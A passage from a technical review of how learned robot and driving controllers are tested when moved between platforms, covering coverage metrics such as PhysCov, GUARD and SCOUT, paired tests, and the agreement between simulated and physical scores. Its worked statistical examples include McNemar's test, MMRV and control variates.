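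Hourglass was also tested on two simulated robots that it had not trained on. Jackal, a small wheeled robot, is within the range of sizes used in training but turns differently. Hourglass did better on it than the planner, which mostly ran out of time. The other robot, iw.hub, is 1.42 m long, while the longest training robot is 0.89 m. On iw.hub, Hourglass failed mostly by colliding and did worse than the planner, which checks the robot's outline explicitly. Averaging the two results would hide this weakness with long robots.

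The physical test used a Scout Mini, whose wheels slip sideways in turns. After the three minutes of remote-controlled driving, the robot reached its goal without a collision or human help in all four runs that Wang and colleagues present. Four successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 47%. For safety, they limited the robot to 0.25 m/s, a quarter of its permitted speed. With its measured time constant of 0.2 s, it travels about 5 cm after a command to stop, compared with 20 cm at its full permitted speed. The runs therefore show that Hourglass can interpret images from a physical camera, but they barely test how well it handles the robot's dynamics.

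### Separating controller failures from impossible tasks

To find out what a change of body does, testers can run matched pairs that differ only in the body. OmniAct-Bench does not provide such pairs, because each arm has its own scenes and only 1.3 recordings on average. A low score for short arms could come from the arms or from the scenes they happened to get. The software can rebuild both the arm and the scene, however, so testers could place two arms in the same scene. A paired test has five steps:

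1. **Fix the task.** The scene, the starting positions and the events are the same for both bodies. The tester saves the finished scene as well as its random seed, because a different body can change the order in which a simulator uses its random numbers.
2. **Check each body.** If a gap is narrower than the robot or an object is out of reach, the result is "impossible", not "fail".
3. **Run a reference controller on each body.** It may have advantages that the controller under test lacks, such as a complete map or more time, because it only has to show that the task can be done.
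4. **Run the learned controller on each body,** with repetitions if the results vary.
5. **Classify the results:**

| Reference controller | Learned controller | Conclusion for this body |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The task is possible, and the controller can do it |
| Succeeds | Fails | The controller is at fault |
| Fails | Succeeds | The task is possible, and the reference is too weak |
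| Fails | Fails | Unresolved, unless the check in step 2 proves the task impossible |

On TRON1, the reference planner, which had the complete map, succeeded in 55.7% of the runs and Hourglass in 71.5%, so in at least 15.8% of the runs Hourglass reached a goal that the planner did not. The planner's failure therefore does not prove that a task is impossible, and a tester who assumed it did would have discarded those successes. Adding a different kind of reference, such as a person with a remote control, reduces the number of unresolved cases.

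Suppose a controller attempts 200 tasks that both bodies passed in step 2. It succeeds on both bodies in 110 tasks, only on body A in 40, only on body B in 10 and on neither in 40. The success rates are 75% on A and 60% on B. McNemar's test, which Wang and colleagues use to compare controllers run by run, looks only at the tasks with different results:

(40 − 10)²/(40 + 10) = 18

If the bodies were equally difficult, a value this high would occur about twice in 100,000 experiments. The test shows that the body matters, but not why. To find out why, the tester checks whether the reference can complete the 40 tasks that failed only on B. If it completes 28 of them on B, those are failures of the controller. The other 12 remain unresolved, and the engineers should examine them before trying to repair the controller.

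With generated bodies, the tester can change one property at a time. If the controller succeeds on the original body but fails when only the forearm is shortened by 10 cm, and the reference still succeeds on the shortened body, the controller has trouble with that length. The surgical-robot method that moved to a Kinova arm could use the same design, with needle positions that both robots can reach.

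### Driving systems moved between vehicle models

Companies that develop self-driving vehicles face the same problem whenever they adopt a new car or truck, and they often have to move more than one learned controller. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the robotaxi company Waymo describes a small number of large learned models and a separate AI-based safety layer that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic law. A vehicle with weaker brakes would affect both the models and the safety layer, because a path that one car can follow safely may be too demanding for another.

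When it introduced its sixth generation of sensors and computers, Waymo (2024) wrote that it tests new hardware from single components up to the whole system, using structured tests, road driving and simulation. It added that data from earlier generations greatly reduces the distance needed for training and validation. According to Waymo (2026), the sixth generation runs on two vehicles, the Ojai and the Hyundai IONIQ 5, and the company rearranges the sensors and adapts its AI for each. In February 2026, the Ojai was about to drive without a human specialist. That July, Waymo announced that the IONIQ 5 was still starting with a specialist on board so that the company could validate the system on that car too.

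*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a separate process for new software. Waymo runs each candidate release through a set of simulated concrete scenarios and compares the collisions and serious injuries with fixed acceptance criteria. For a new operating area, the company also records which scenarios it carried over and which it created, and the same record would be useful for a new vehicle.

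In June 2026, Waymo reported that its vehicles had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers, over more than 220 million miles. The announcement gives separate results for Atlanta, but not for any vehicle model. The data end in March 2026, before the IONIQ 5 began to drive autonomously, so they do not cover that car.

In 2022 the British company Wayve announced that a model trained on a car could drive a delivery van without retraining (Payne, 2022, *Wayve AI crosses vehicle types*). In 2025 it said that performance on a new vehicle platform had improved eightfold after 100 hours of data from that vehicle, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. The later claim concerns a known task on a new vehicle after practice, and it implies that the system drove much worse before the practice. The ratio alone does not show how good the result was, since an eightfold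 improvement could mean going from one intervention per kilometre to one every 8 km, or from one every 1,000 km to one every 8,000 km.

Waabi (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, makes the strongest claim. Its system had learned to drive a Peterbilt 579, and the company says it then drove a Volvo VNL Autonomous on motorways and city streets from the first mile, with no new simulated or physical data and no human intervention. The two trucks differ in their sensors, controls and physical characteristics. The announcement gives no distance, failure rate or test procedure. Without the distance, readers cannot judge how often the system would need intervention, because even 1,000 miles without one would be compatible with a true rate of about one every 330 miles. The announcement also does not compare the two trucks on the same tests. Waabi could compare them on a closed track by repeating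 the same cut-ins and obstacles with both trucks, using a professional driver as the reference.

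## Measuring coverage when platforms differ

Running two trucks through the same cut-ins and obstacles shows how the trucks differ in those tests, but not how much of their driving the tests represent. Coverage measures this as the number of items the tests have exercised divided by the number of items in a stated set. The set is hard to choose because it may include situations that one machine can encounter and another cannot. The same tests can therefore give a different percentage on each platform.

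### What testers can count

*Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles* (Tahir and Alexander, 2021) reviewed 26 studies published up to August 2019. Twelve measured the share of requirements tested, eight the share of scenarios and six the share of situations. Only two studies used both simulation and hardware, so most did not have to deal with differences between platforms.

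| What testers count | Denominator | Effect of a new platform |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter cells | All cells in a grid over the parameter ranges, or only the feasible ones | The grid can stay the same, but the feasible part changes |
| Combinations of factors (t-way coverage) | Every possible combination of values for any t factors | Combinations that the platform cannot run drop out |
| Situations | A list of situations the machine could meet | The list changes with the task, the place and what the sensors can detect |
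| Physically reachable space | All the different surroundings within the vehicle's reach | It changes with speed, dynamics and sensors |
| Failure types | All the ways the machine can fail, which nobody knows | Some types disappear and new ones appear |

Testers have to measure coverage of failure types against the types found so far, as Sorokin and colleagues did with SimFusion's failure clusters. Finding a new type can therefore lower the coverage of an old set of tests.

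Coverage also depends on the level of detail at which situations are counted. *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Tahir and Alexander, 2021) tests a simulated car at a T-junction, varying the routes of two cars in 12 ways and eight properties of the weather and road surface at six levels each. The software counts each route variation and each level separately, which gives 12 + 8 × 6 = 60 items, and 12 well-chosen runs could cover them all. Counting complete combinations instead would give 12 × 6⁸, or about 20 million.

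Neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that the tests activate, keeps the same denominator on every platform because the network has the same neurons in every vehicle. However, *Towards Reliable AI* (Neelofar and Aleti, 2023) points out that such measures need access to the inside of the system. These measures also don't show which road situations the vehicle has met.

### PhysCov: what the vehicle could reach

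Hildebrandt, von Stein and Elbaum (2023), in *PhysCov*, measure coverage from the vehicle's point of view. Their method uses the sensor readings and the vehicle's dynamics, so it applies to learned and conventional controllers alike. It works as follows:

1. **Read the sensors.** The readings, such as distances to nearby objects, describe the surroundings at that moment.
2. **Calculate the reachable region.** From the vehicle's current state and its dynamics, the software works out where the vehicle could physically go.
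3. **Combine the two.** Objects outside the reachable region are less relevant to what the vehicle does next, so the software concentrates on the surroundings inside it.
4. **Simplify.** The software describes this region with an approximate geometric shape. A coarser shape takes less computation but makes more scenes look the same.
5. **Compare.** Tests with the same description probably exercise the same behaviour, so they count once. A test with a new description raises coverage.

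Suppose the software looks two seconds ahead and rounds distances to the nearest 5 m. Four scenes have a parked van 3 m, 12 m or 20 m ahead, or no van at all. A car at 15 m/s can travel 30 m in that time, so it gets four different descriptions. A delivery robot at 2 m/s can travel only 4 m. For the robot, only the van at 3 m is within reach, and the other three scenes look the same. The four scenes therefore add four items to the car's coverage and two to the robot's. (The figures are invented and ignore acceleration.)

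The natural denominator for coverage is the set of possible descriptions, which also differs between the car and the robot. Ten distinct descriptions could be a much smaller share of what the car can meet than of what the robot can meet, so testers cannot compare the raw counts.

Sensors also change the result. A scanner with a 10 m range would miss the van at 12 m, even on the fast car. Ponn, Müller and Diermeyer (2020) simulated several sensor configurations in *Systematic Analysis of the Sensor Coverage of Automated Vehicles* and found significant differences in coverage. They conclude that testers should select scenarios separately for each system.

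Hildebrandt and colleagues applied PhysCov to two automated vehicles in two simulators and reported a high positive correlation between coverage and the number of crashes found. They also measured how much computation its scene descriptions take and how precisely they distinguish scenes. Because both the vehicle and the simulator differed, a gap between the two coverage scores could come from either.

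### A score without a fixed list

A coverage score can also give partial credit. In *Coverage Explorer* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023), the user chooses which properties of the system's state to measure and sets limits for each. Every visited state then contributes a bell curve, and the score is the area under the highest curve at each point:

S = ∫ max N(P(y), σ²)(b) db

Here P(y) is the position of a visited state y on the chosen scale, σ is the width of the curves, and the integral runs over all points b within the limits. On a scale from 0 to 100, states at 20 and 60 together score about 2. Adding a state at 25 raises the score only to 2.595, because its curve overlaps the one at 20.

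These numbers give a width of 3, which limits the score of any set of tests to about 13.3, so the three states reach 20% of the maximum. On a machine that can only reach values up to 50, the maximum would be 6.6, and the states at 20 and 25 alone would reach 24%. The second machine would score a higher percentage with fewer states because its range of reachable values is smaller.

### Two platforms, four percentages

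The same effect appears with ordinary cells. Suppose vehicle A can run 80 cells and has tested 60, and vehicle B can run 50 and has tested 40. Both can run 40 of the cells, and 20 of those have a test on both vehicles. One breakdown that fits these totals is:

| | Cells | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A can run | 40 | 30 | – | – |
| Only B can run | 10 | – | 10 | – |
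| Both can run | 40 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 60 | 40 | 20 |

This gives four coverage figures, each of which supports a different claim:

| Coverage | Calculation | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 60 of 80 | A has run three quarters of the cells it can run |
| 80% | 40 of 50 | B has run four fifths of the cells it can run |
| 89% | 80 of 90 | At least one vehicle has run most of the cells that either can run |
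| 50% | 20 of 40 | Testers can compare verdicts in half of the shared cells |

B's coverage is higher than A's although B has run fewer cells. Similarly, a speed limit that ruled out exactly the 20 cells A has not tested would raise A's coverage from 75% to 100% without any new tests. Excluding those cells is legitimate only if the limit also applies when A is in service.

The 89% figure makes coverage look best and is the easiest to misuse. It measures how widely the testing programme has exercised the controller, but it is weak evidence about either vehicle, because 60 of the 80 tested cells have been tested on only one of them. In 20 of those 60, the other vehicle could run the same test and might get a different verdict.

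A claim that verdicts transfer between the two vehicles depends on the share of their common cells that were tested on both, here 20 of 40 (50%). If the verdicts match in 18 of those 20 cells, the agreement rate is 90%. Across all 40 cells, the rate could be anywhere from 45% (18 of 40) to 95% (38 of 40), depending on the other 20. It is probably close to 90% if the tester chose the 20 cells at random, but it may not be if they are the easiest cells.

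With this breakdown, 20 more runs, ten on each vehicle, would complete the comparison. Coverage would rise to 87.5% for A and 100% for B, and all the shared cells would have two verdicts. The 89% would not change, because the new runs would cover only cells already tested on the other vehicle.

All of this assumes that a cell contains the same physical tests on both machines, which may not be true in the surgical-robot study because its needle depths are relative.

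### The platform as a factor

T-way coverage assumes that most faults depend on the interaction of at most t factors. A set of tests has full two-way coverage if every pair of values from two different factors, such as rain and a cut-in, appears in at least one test. Testers can treat the platform as one more factor. ASAM's *7.5 Coverage*, a chapter of the OpenSCENARIO standard, gives a similar example of testing a cut-in from both sides and with all kinds of vehicles.

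Take two platforms, three kinds of weather, three events, and day or night. There are 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 36 complete combinations but only 37 pairs of values, and each test covers six pairs. Nine tests can cover them all:

| Test | Weather | Event | Platform | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | Cut-in | A | Day |
| 2 | Clear | Pedestrian | B | Night |
| 3 | Clear | Braking car | B | Night |
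| 4 | Rain | Cut-in | B | Night |
| 5 | Rain | Pedestrian | B | Day |
| 6 | Rain | Braking car | A | Day |
| 7 | Fog | Cut-in | A | Night |
| 8 | Fog | Pedestrian | A | Night |
| 9 | Fog | Braking car | B | Day |

The tests expose each platform to every kind of weather, every event, and both day and night. But no test runs on both platforms, so the tester cannot calculate an agreement rate despite full two-way coverage. If A fails test 8, which combines fog, a pedestrian and night, the tests don't show whether B would fail under the same conditions.

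The solution is to leave the platform out when choosing the nine tests and then run each test on both platforms. This takes 18 runs, half of the full 36, and gives nine paired verdicts. It also covers every combination of a platform with any two other values.

The coverage denominator must exclude combinations that a platform cannot run. If B's sensors are not approved for fog, excluding the pair of B and fog leaves 36 pairs. The test report should still list that pair as a limitation of B.

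### GUARD: predicting the verdicts between tests

Grids and t-way sets both use one test to represent a group of similar ones. *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, by Tu, Suo and colleagues, presents GUARD, which instead estimates the result at every point of the parameter space. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value and its uncertainty from nearby results.

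Suppose a test passes if the car stays at least 1 m from everything else. At an untested point, the model predicts a smallest distance μ with a standard deviation σ. The probability of a pass is

Φ((μ − 1)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With μ = 1.6 m and σ = 0.3 m, the probability is 98%. At a threshold of 95%, GUARD would classify this point as a pass. With μ = 1.2 m it is only 75%, and GUARD would classify the point as unknown. Each new test goes where the model is uncertain or where the predicted distance is close to 1 m.

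Tu and colleagues tried GUARD on a motion planner, which is only one part of a driving system. They used ten simulated scenarios, each with five parameters and a limit of 1,000 tests. They define coverage as the share of the parameter space that a method classifies as pass or fail, including points it has not tested.

| Method | Space classified | Failures identified | Failures among predicted passes |
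|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD | 94.3% | 58.9% | 5.9% |
| Two-way tests | 92.2% | 24.3% | 18.2% |
| Three-way tests | 92.4% | 22.5% | 20.9% |
| Grid | 87.7% | 25.0% | 18.9% |
| Conformal inference, with cells of varying size | 89.6% | 16.6% | 23.8% |
| HiddenGems, which predicts results for grid cells | 72.8% | 14.8% | 16.0% |

GUARD's coverage is only two points higher than the two-way tests' coverage, but GUARD found more than twice as many of the failures. It still missed about two in five of them.

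With 12 levels per parameter, each group of three parameters has 1,728 combinations, so 1,000 tests can run at most 58% of them. The 92.4% three-way result therefore measures the share of the space the method made predictions about, not the share it tested.

Tu and colleagues calculated the true verdicts by interpolating between results on a fine grid. This may make the boundary between passing and failing smoother than it is in the simulator, which could favour a method that assumes smoothness. The map also applies only to one planner in one simulator. A vehicle with weaker brakes would have a larger failure region, so the tester would need new runs to redraw the map.

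### SCOUT: labelling recorded drives

The first problem with recorded driving is finding out which situations occurred. In the preprint *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) count 68 types of conflict between road users, such as a car turning across another's path. They took the types from a large American study of human drivers. The number of types can serve as the denominator for coverage and stay the same when the vehicle changes. However, the total is not entirely clear, because the four groups they use contain 75 types in the preprint's table.

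People need 10 to 15 minutes to label a scene, so Yildiz and colleagues trained a vision-language model on labelled scenes and used it to label 80,000 more. They then used these labels to train SCOUT, a much smaller network whose input is data that the vehicle's perception software has already computed.

| | Vision-language model | SCOUT |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Time per scene | 69.4 s | 7.3 s |
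| Graphics memory | 42.7 GB | 1.6 GB |

SCOUT is nearly ten times as fast, with a small loss of accuracy. However, the labels that Yildiz and colleagues treat as human came mostly from automated rules. Two of their figures are also hard to reconcile. The larger model matched 84.5% of the individual reference labels, and it matched every label in 76.2% of the scenes. All its errors would then be in the other 23.8% of scenes, where it would get an average of about 44 of the 68 labels wrong.

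Labelling errors matter most for rare situations. If the software wrongly reports a type of conflict in one scene out of 1,000, it would produce about 90 false reports in 90,000 scenes, and the conflict would count as covered even if the vehicle had never encountered it. A person should therefore check at least one recording of each rare type of situation.

Yildiz and colleagues argue that PhysCov and GUARD are hard to generalise across platforms because they depend on explicit environment models or simulator features. SCOUT has a similar limitation, because a vehicle with different sensors or perception software produces different internal data. SCOUT would probably need retraining before it could label that vehicle's drives.

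### Coverage dimensions from physical failure modes

The methods so far don't settle which parameters belong in the set. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* starts with how a manoeuvre can physically fail. The controller, G-Maneuver, performs a J-turn, in which a car reverses, spins through 180° and drives forwards in the same direction of travel. It follows a fixed schedule of commands, unlike most learned controllers, which calculate a new command at every step. Language-model agents tuned the schedule and the conditions for switching from one phase to the next over repeated simulated trials.

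| How the manoeuvre can fail | Measurement | Coverage dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| The car turns too little or too far | Change of heading | Heading threshold, reverse-speed threshold, initial state |
| The tyres reach their grip limit | Sideways acceleration | Weather and road friction |
| The rotation gets out of control | Rate of rotation | Reverse-speed threshold, steering input |
| The car rolls too much | Roll angle | Reverse-speed threshold, road friction |

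The test grid combined four kinds of weather, four waiting times before the manoeuvre, four reverse-speed thresholds and three heading thresholds. It also included two times of day and three lengths of recording after the manoeuvre, neither of which should have affected the result. This gave 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 1,152 trials, each run once in CARLA. Even this exhaustive test left out steering input, which the study lists as one of its dimensions.

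A trial passed if the car turned within 10° of 180° and was no longer spinning or sliding much at the end. Only 195 trials passed (16.9%), compared with a reported success rate of 90.11% under the training conditions. The new conditions explain only part of the drop, because the trials also varied two thresholds in the controller's own schedule. Half of the 12 threshold combinations never passed, and the best passed in 56.2% of its trials.

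The shortest waiting time is also an example of a cell that may not exist on every platform. In 288 trials, the test began 0.5 s after the simulator placed the car. None of these trials passed, probably because the car was still settling on its suspension. A physical car already standing in a car park has no such settling period. The pass rate for the remaining trials is 22.6%.

### Finding the boundary with fewer trials

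The study then checked whether an adaptive method could find the same pattern with fewer trials. Each time the method chose a trial, it received the recorded result from the full grid, so the check required no new simulations.

1. **Corners.** It tried every combination of the lowest and highest values in each kind of weather (128 trials).
2. **Edges.** Where two trials along one dimension had different verdicts, it tried the point halfway between them, and repeated this until the two were neighbours (60 trials).
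3. **Interior.** It tried the middle values, in case the corners had missed something (32 trials).
4. **Safe zones.** It tried every neighbour of each passing trial (411 trials).

The method used 631 trials, or 55% of the grid, and found 181 of the 195 passing trials. Choosing 631 trials at random would have found about 107.

Every level of every dimension appeared in at least one trial, so coverage was complete by one measure, though four well-chosen trials could have achieved that. The second measure, boundary coverage, considers the passing trials that are next to a failing one and gives the share of them that the method found. All 195 passing trials were next to a failing one, and the method found 181 of them, so boundary coverage was 92.8%. The 14 it missed were all the passing trials in two threshold combinations, where only 12 and 2 of 96 trials passed.

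Calculating the 92.8% required the exhaustive grid. A tester who ran only the 631 trials would not know how many passing trials were missing. Boundary coverage also depends on the oracle. The simulator's built-in score gave a different verdict in 191 trials, and its best threshold combination never completed the turn under the stricter rule.

The two dimensions that had no effect made the grid six times larger. Without them, it has 192 trials, fewer than a third of the number the adaptive method used. The extra trials were still useful as repetitions. Since 195 is not a multiple of six, at least one set of otherwise identical conditions must have produced both passes and failures.

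### Two turns on a physical car

A Mini Cooper S with a steering robot then made two J-turns in an open car park, reversing at about 6 m/s, a speed at which the simulation predicted that the manoeuvre could succeed. The car turned 179.3° and 170.7°. Both were within the permitted 10° of the 180° target, the second by only 0.7°.

Two successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 22%, and they cover at most two of the 1,152 cells on the physical platform. Choosing conditions that were safe in simulation was sensible, since a failed J-turn can roll the car over, but such tests can reveal only failures that the simulation missed. To find false alarms, testers would need to try some of the 957 conditions that failed in simulation, perhaps beginning with those in which the car turned too little at low speed.

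### Does higher coverage find more faults?

The correlation between PhysCov and crashes suggests that higher coverage helps expose failures, but the number of tests alone can produce such a correlation. A thousand random tests will usually cover more than a hundred would, and also cause more crashes. To separate the two effects, testers have to compare test sets of the same size, or at least the same running time.

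Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, compared two ways of generating test maps for a simple rule-based car. They divided situations into 216 cells according to three distances, such as the distance between the car's starting point and its destination. One generator ran a random map only if it filled a new cell, and the other ran every map it produced. With the same computing time, the first covered about 80% of the cells and the second 36%. The first was only very slightly better at finding deliberately added faults.

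Coverage had little chance to help in this experiment. Hawkins and Alexander chose seven of their 20 faults, partly because they were easy to trigger, and almost any set of tests will find an easy fault. The three distances also had little to do with some of the faults, such as looking in the wrong direction while overtaking. Hawkins and Alexander expect coverage to be more valuable for complex, mature software.

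The T-junction tests in CARLA used a learned network to detect the other car, with conventional planning and control. Each generator had 100 runs per fault:

| Collisions in 100 runs | Random | Guided by coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No added fault | 30 | 30 |
| Detector needs 95% confidence | 69 | 58 |
| Car reacts only to vehicles in the centre of the image | 54 | 51 |
| Car reacts only at very short distances | 40 | 37 |

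Random testing caused more collisions with every fault. But both methods exposed all three faults, so the collision counts don't measure how many faults each method found. The largest gap, 69 to 58, would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

Tahir and Alexander see the benefit of coverage in making failure rates easier to compare across combinations of routes. Their guided tests were spread more evenly over the 12 combinations. The rates are still rough estimates, because 100 runs leave only about eight for each combination. If four of eight runs fail, the true rate could be anywhere between 16% and 84%.

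GUARD's results are similarly mixed. The method with the lowest coverage identified the fewest failures, and the one with the highest identified the most. Among the methods in between, the grid identified slightly more failures than the two-way and three-way tests despite its lower coverage. The surgical-robot tests are a stronger warning, because they missed four of seven failure patterns even though they covered every cell.

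Coverage is therefore better at showing which conditions are untested than at predicting how many faults the tests will find. An empty cell is definitely a gap, but a filled cell may contain only one easy test. How much a new test adds depends on whether the counted dimensions affect the failure, which is the argument for deriving those dimensions from physical failure modes.

To check separately whether coverage on one platform predicts failures on another, a tester could build several test sets of equal size but different coverage on the source, run them all on the target and count the distinct failures from each set. For vehicles A and B, the tests would have to come from the 40 cells that both can run.

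## Estimating real performance from simulated and physical tests

Coverage shows which conditions the tests include, but not how often the controller will succeed on the physical machine. Physical tests measure this success rate directly, but a laboratory may have time for only a hundred of them. Simulation can provide many more tests, though its results may be systematically wrong. Testers can still use it to choose the best of several controllers if it puts them in the right order, but to estimate a success rate they need correct scores or a way to correct them.

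### Two measures of agreement

Suppose three controllers succeed in 80%, 60% and 40% of physical tests and in 40%, 30% and 20% of simulated ones. The usual measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation coefficient,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²),

where x is a simulated score, y the physical score of the same controller, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. It is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relationship. Here the top of the fraction is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04 and the bottom is √(0.02 × 0.08) = 0.04. The correlation is therefore perfect, although the simulator halves every score. A tester who picks the controller with the highest simulated score picks the right one, but a tester who requires a success rate of 70% would wrongly reject it.

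Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) introduced a measure that concerns only the order, the mean maximum rank violation, in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, the study behind the SIMPLER benchmark. When the simulator puts two controllers in the wrong order, the violation is the difference between their physical scores. Each controller receives its largest violation, and the measure is the average over all K controllers:

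MMRV = (1/K) Σᵢ maxⱼ |yᵢ − yⱼ| · [1 if i and j are in the wrong order, otherwise 0]

In the example, the measure is 0, the best possible value. If the simulated scores were 30%, 40% and 20%, the first two controllers would swap ranks, and the measure would be (0.2 + 0.2 + 0)/3 = 0.13. If those two had physical scores of 61% and 60%, the same swap would give only 0.007, because choosing the worse controller would lower the physical score by only one percentage point.

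### Three high correlations

Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*, and Lu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *WorldComposer*, both preprints, report high correlations between simulated and physical results for learned robot controllers. So does X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), a company publication. The three figures describe different things:

| | Jeon and colleagues | Lu and colleagues | X Square Robot |
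|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Learned video model | Physics simulator with rooms built from photographs | Physics simulator adjusted to match the robot |
| Robot | One arm with three cameras | Two small SO-101 arms | A two-armed robot |
| Controllers | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Tasks | Those of the RoboArena benchmark | 3 | 8 |
| Each point in the correlation | One controller | One controller at one of four difficulty levels | One task |
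| Main score | Progress from 0 to 5, judged by a language model | Success rate | Progress, judged by fixed rules |
| r with the main score | 0.989 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| r with the success rate | 0.901 | 0.91 | 0.74 |

Jeon and colleagues trained a video model on recordings of physical robots and used it as a simulator. The model takes the latest camera images and the controller's next movement and generates the images that should follow. The controller then reacts to those images, so the test is closed-loop even though no software calculates forces. Each run starts from the first images of a physical test in RoboArena, a benchmark that ranks controllers on physical robots. The 4,186 runs of 30 s took about 100 hours on one type of graphics processor, or 86 s of computing per run.

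Video models make errors that physics simulators do not, such as letting an object vanish from the gripper. A pass/fail oracle would count these errors as controller failures. Jeon and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, give partial credit for what the controller achieved before the video went wrong. This raised r from 0.901 to 0.989, but an average score of 3 out of 5 cannot be converted into a success rate, so the higher correlation supports only ranking controllers. Both correlations also rest on just eight controllers. If these were a random sample of all controllers, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.901 would run from 0.54 to 0.98.

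In a further experiment, an image editor changed the starting scenes to places such as a spacecraft and a mine tunnel, and r was still 0.970. The comparison was with the same RoboArena scores, because no one had run the robots in these new settings. The result shows that the ranking barely changed with the background, but it is not evidence that the video model predicts what would happen in those settings.

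**Errors that cancel.** Lu and colleagues ran 100 simulated and 20 physical trials for each combination of controller, task and difficulty level. Their 0.91 uses averages over the three tasks. The appendix lists all 48 individual results, and these correlate at only 0.80. Part of the drop is noise, since 20 trials can easily miss the true success rate by 20 percentage points, but the averages by task reveal errors too large for that:

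| Average success rate | Simulated | Physical |
|---|---|---|
| Placing tableware | 56.4% | 58.4% |
| Opening a microwave | 58.5% | 71.3% |
| Folding cloth | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| All three tasks | 53.8% | 52.4% |

The simulator underestimated performance with the microwave and overestimated it with the cloth, and the two errors nearly cancelled. The largest overestimate was for the controller SmolVLA, which folded unfamiliar cloth in an unfamiliar room in 38% of simulated trials and 5% of physical ones. The four controllers ranked in the same order by overall average in simulation and on the robot, so the mean maximum rank violation was 0, even though the simulated results for cloth folding were misleading.

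The appendix also says that the controllers were trained on 100 demonstrations per task for the simulated tests and 50 for the physical ones, so each controller appears to have had two separately trained versions. If so, the study compares training methods, and the correlation does not show how well one trained network's simulated score predicts its physical score.

**One controller on eight tasks.** The correlation from X Square Robot shows whether the simulator predicts which tasks are hard for one controller, wall-oss-0.5, but not whether it ranks controllers correctly. Success rates in simulation and on the physical robot correlated at 0.96 on five general tasks, but at 0.74 when three tasks that need precision were included. When the robot had to put a pair of glasses on a shelf, it succeeded in 70% of physical trials and never in simulation. After a failed attempt, the simulated glasses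 could fold up, which the controller could not handle.

A robot can also behave differently in simulated and physical tests even when its success rates are similar. The robot put a spoon in a bowl in 100% of physical trials and 80% of simulated ones. The physical robot picked up the spoon on its first attempt, but the simulated robot needed ten attempts in the run that the report describes.

X Square Robot then ranks four learned controllers in this simulator, including wall-oss-0.5. All four had been trained on simulated demonstrations, whereas wall-oss-0.5 had not been trained on any when the company measured the correlation. The company also tested GPT-6 Astra, which completed 36.2% of tasks in unfamiliar settings, compared with 34.3% for wall-oss-preview, the best of the four. But GPT-6 Astra had a lower progress score than wall-oss-preview, so their order depends on the scoring method.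 The simulator paused for more than 30 s while GPT-6 Astra computed each step, whereas an object rolling on a physical table would keep moving during that time.

### Why a new controller may not fit the pattern

A correlation over a few controllers can be high because their performance differs a lot. Suppose eight controllers have physical success rates spread evenly from 10% to 90%, and the simulator adds a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The expected correlation is about 0.98. If the eight controllers are instead spread between 60% and 65%, it drops to about 0.31. Developers who test a new version against the previous one are usually comparing controllers with similar success rates, as in the second example.

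A new controller may also respond differently to the simulator's errors. In the first example, physical success was always twice the simulated success. A fourth controller, trained on the simulator's images, might reach 45% in simulation. The same ratio would predict 90% on the physical machine, but the controller might reach only 30%. In the Donkey Car experiment described earlier, the conventional controller did better at the bend in simulation, but the learned one did better there on the physical car, so a tester who relied on the simulator would have chosen the wrong controller.

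The tester therefore needs at least some physical tests of a new controller. The remaining question is how much simulated tests can add to them.

### Correcting a physical average

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use control variates, an established statistical technique. The tester runs n test cases both on the physical machine and in the simulator, and N further test cases only in the simulator. The estimate of physical performance is

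μ̂ = F̄ − β(Ḡₙ − Ḡ_N),

where F̄ is the average physical result, Ḡₙ the average simulated result of the same n cases, Ḡ_N the average of the N extra simulations, and β a weight.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 60% of 100 physical tests. In the simulator it also succeeds in 60% of those 100 cases, but in only 56% of 900 others, which suggests that the 100 cases were slightly easier than average. With β = 0.71, the estimate falls to 60 − 0.71 × 4 ≈ 57.2%. If the simulator is too pessimistic by the same amount everywhere, the error doesn't affect the estimate, because it cancels when the tester subtracts one simulated average from the other.

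To find the best β, let σ² be the variance of the physical results, σ_G² the variance of the simulated results and ρ the correlation between the two across test cases. The extra simulations are independent of the paired tests, so the variances add up:

Var(μ̂) = σ²/n − 2βρσσ_G/n + β²σ_G²(1/n + 1/N)

The first term is the uncertainty of the physical average alone. The second is the reduction from the paired simulations, and the third is the noise that the simulations add. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

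β = N/(n + N) · ρσ/σ_G,

and inserting this β leaves

Var(μ̂) = (σ²/n) · (1 − ρ²N/(n + N)).

With n = 100, N = 900 and ρ = 0.8, the bracket is 1 − 0.64 × 0.9 = 0.424. The estimate is as precise as 100/0.424 ≈ 236 physical tests without simulation. In the example, the 95% margin of error shrinks from about 9.6 to 6.3 percentage points. The gain depends heavily on ρ:

| Correlation ρ | 100 paired tests and 900 extra simulations are worth |
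|---|---|
| 0.2 | 104 physical tests |
| 0.5 | 129 |
| 0.8 | 236 |
| 0.95 | 533 |

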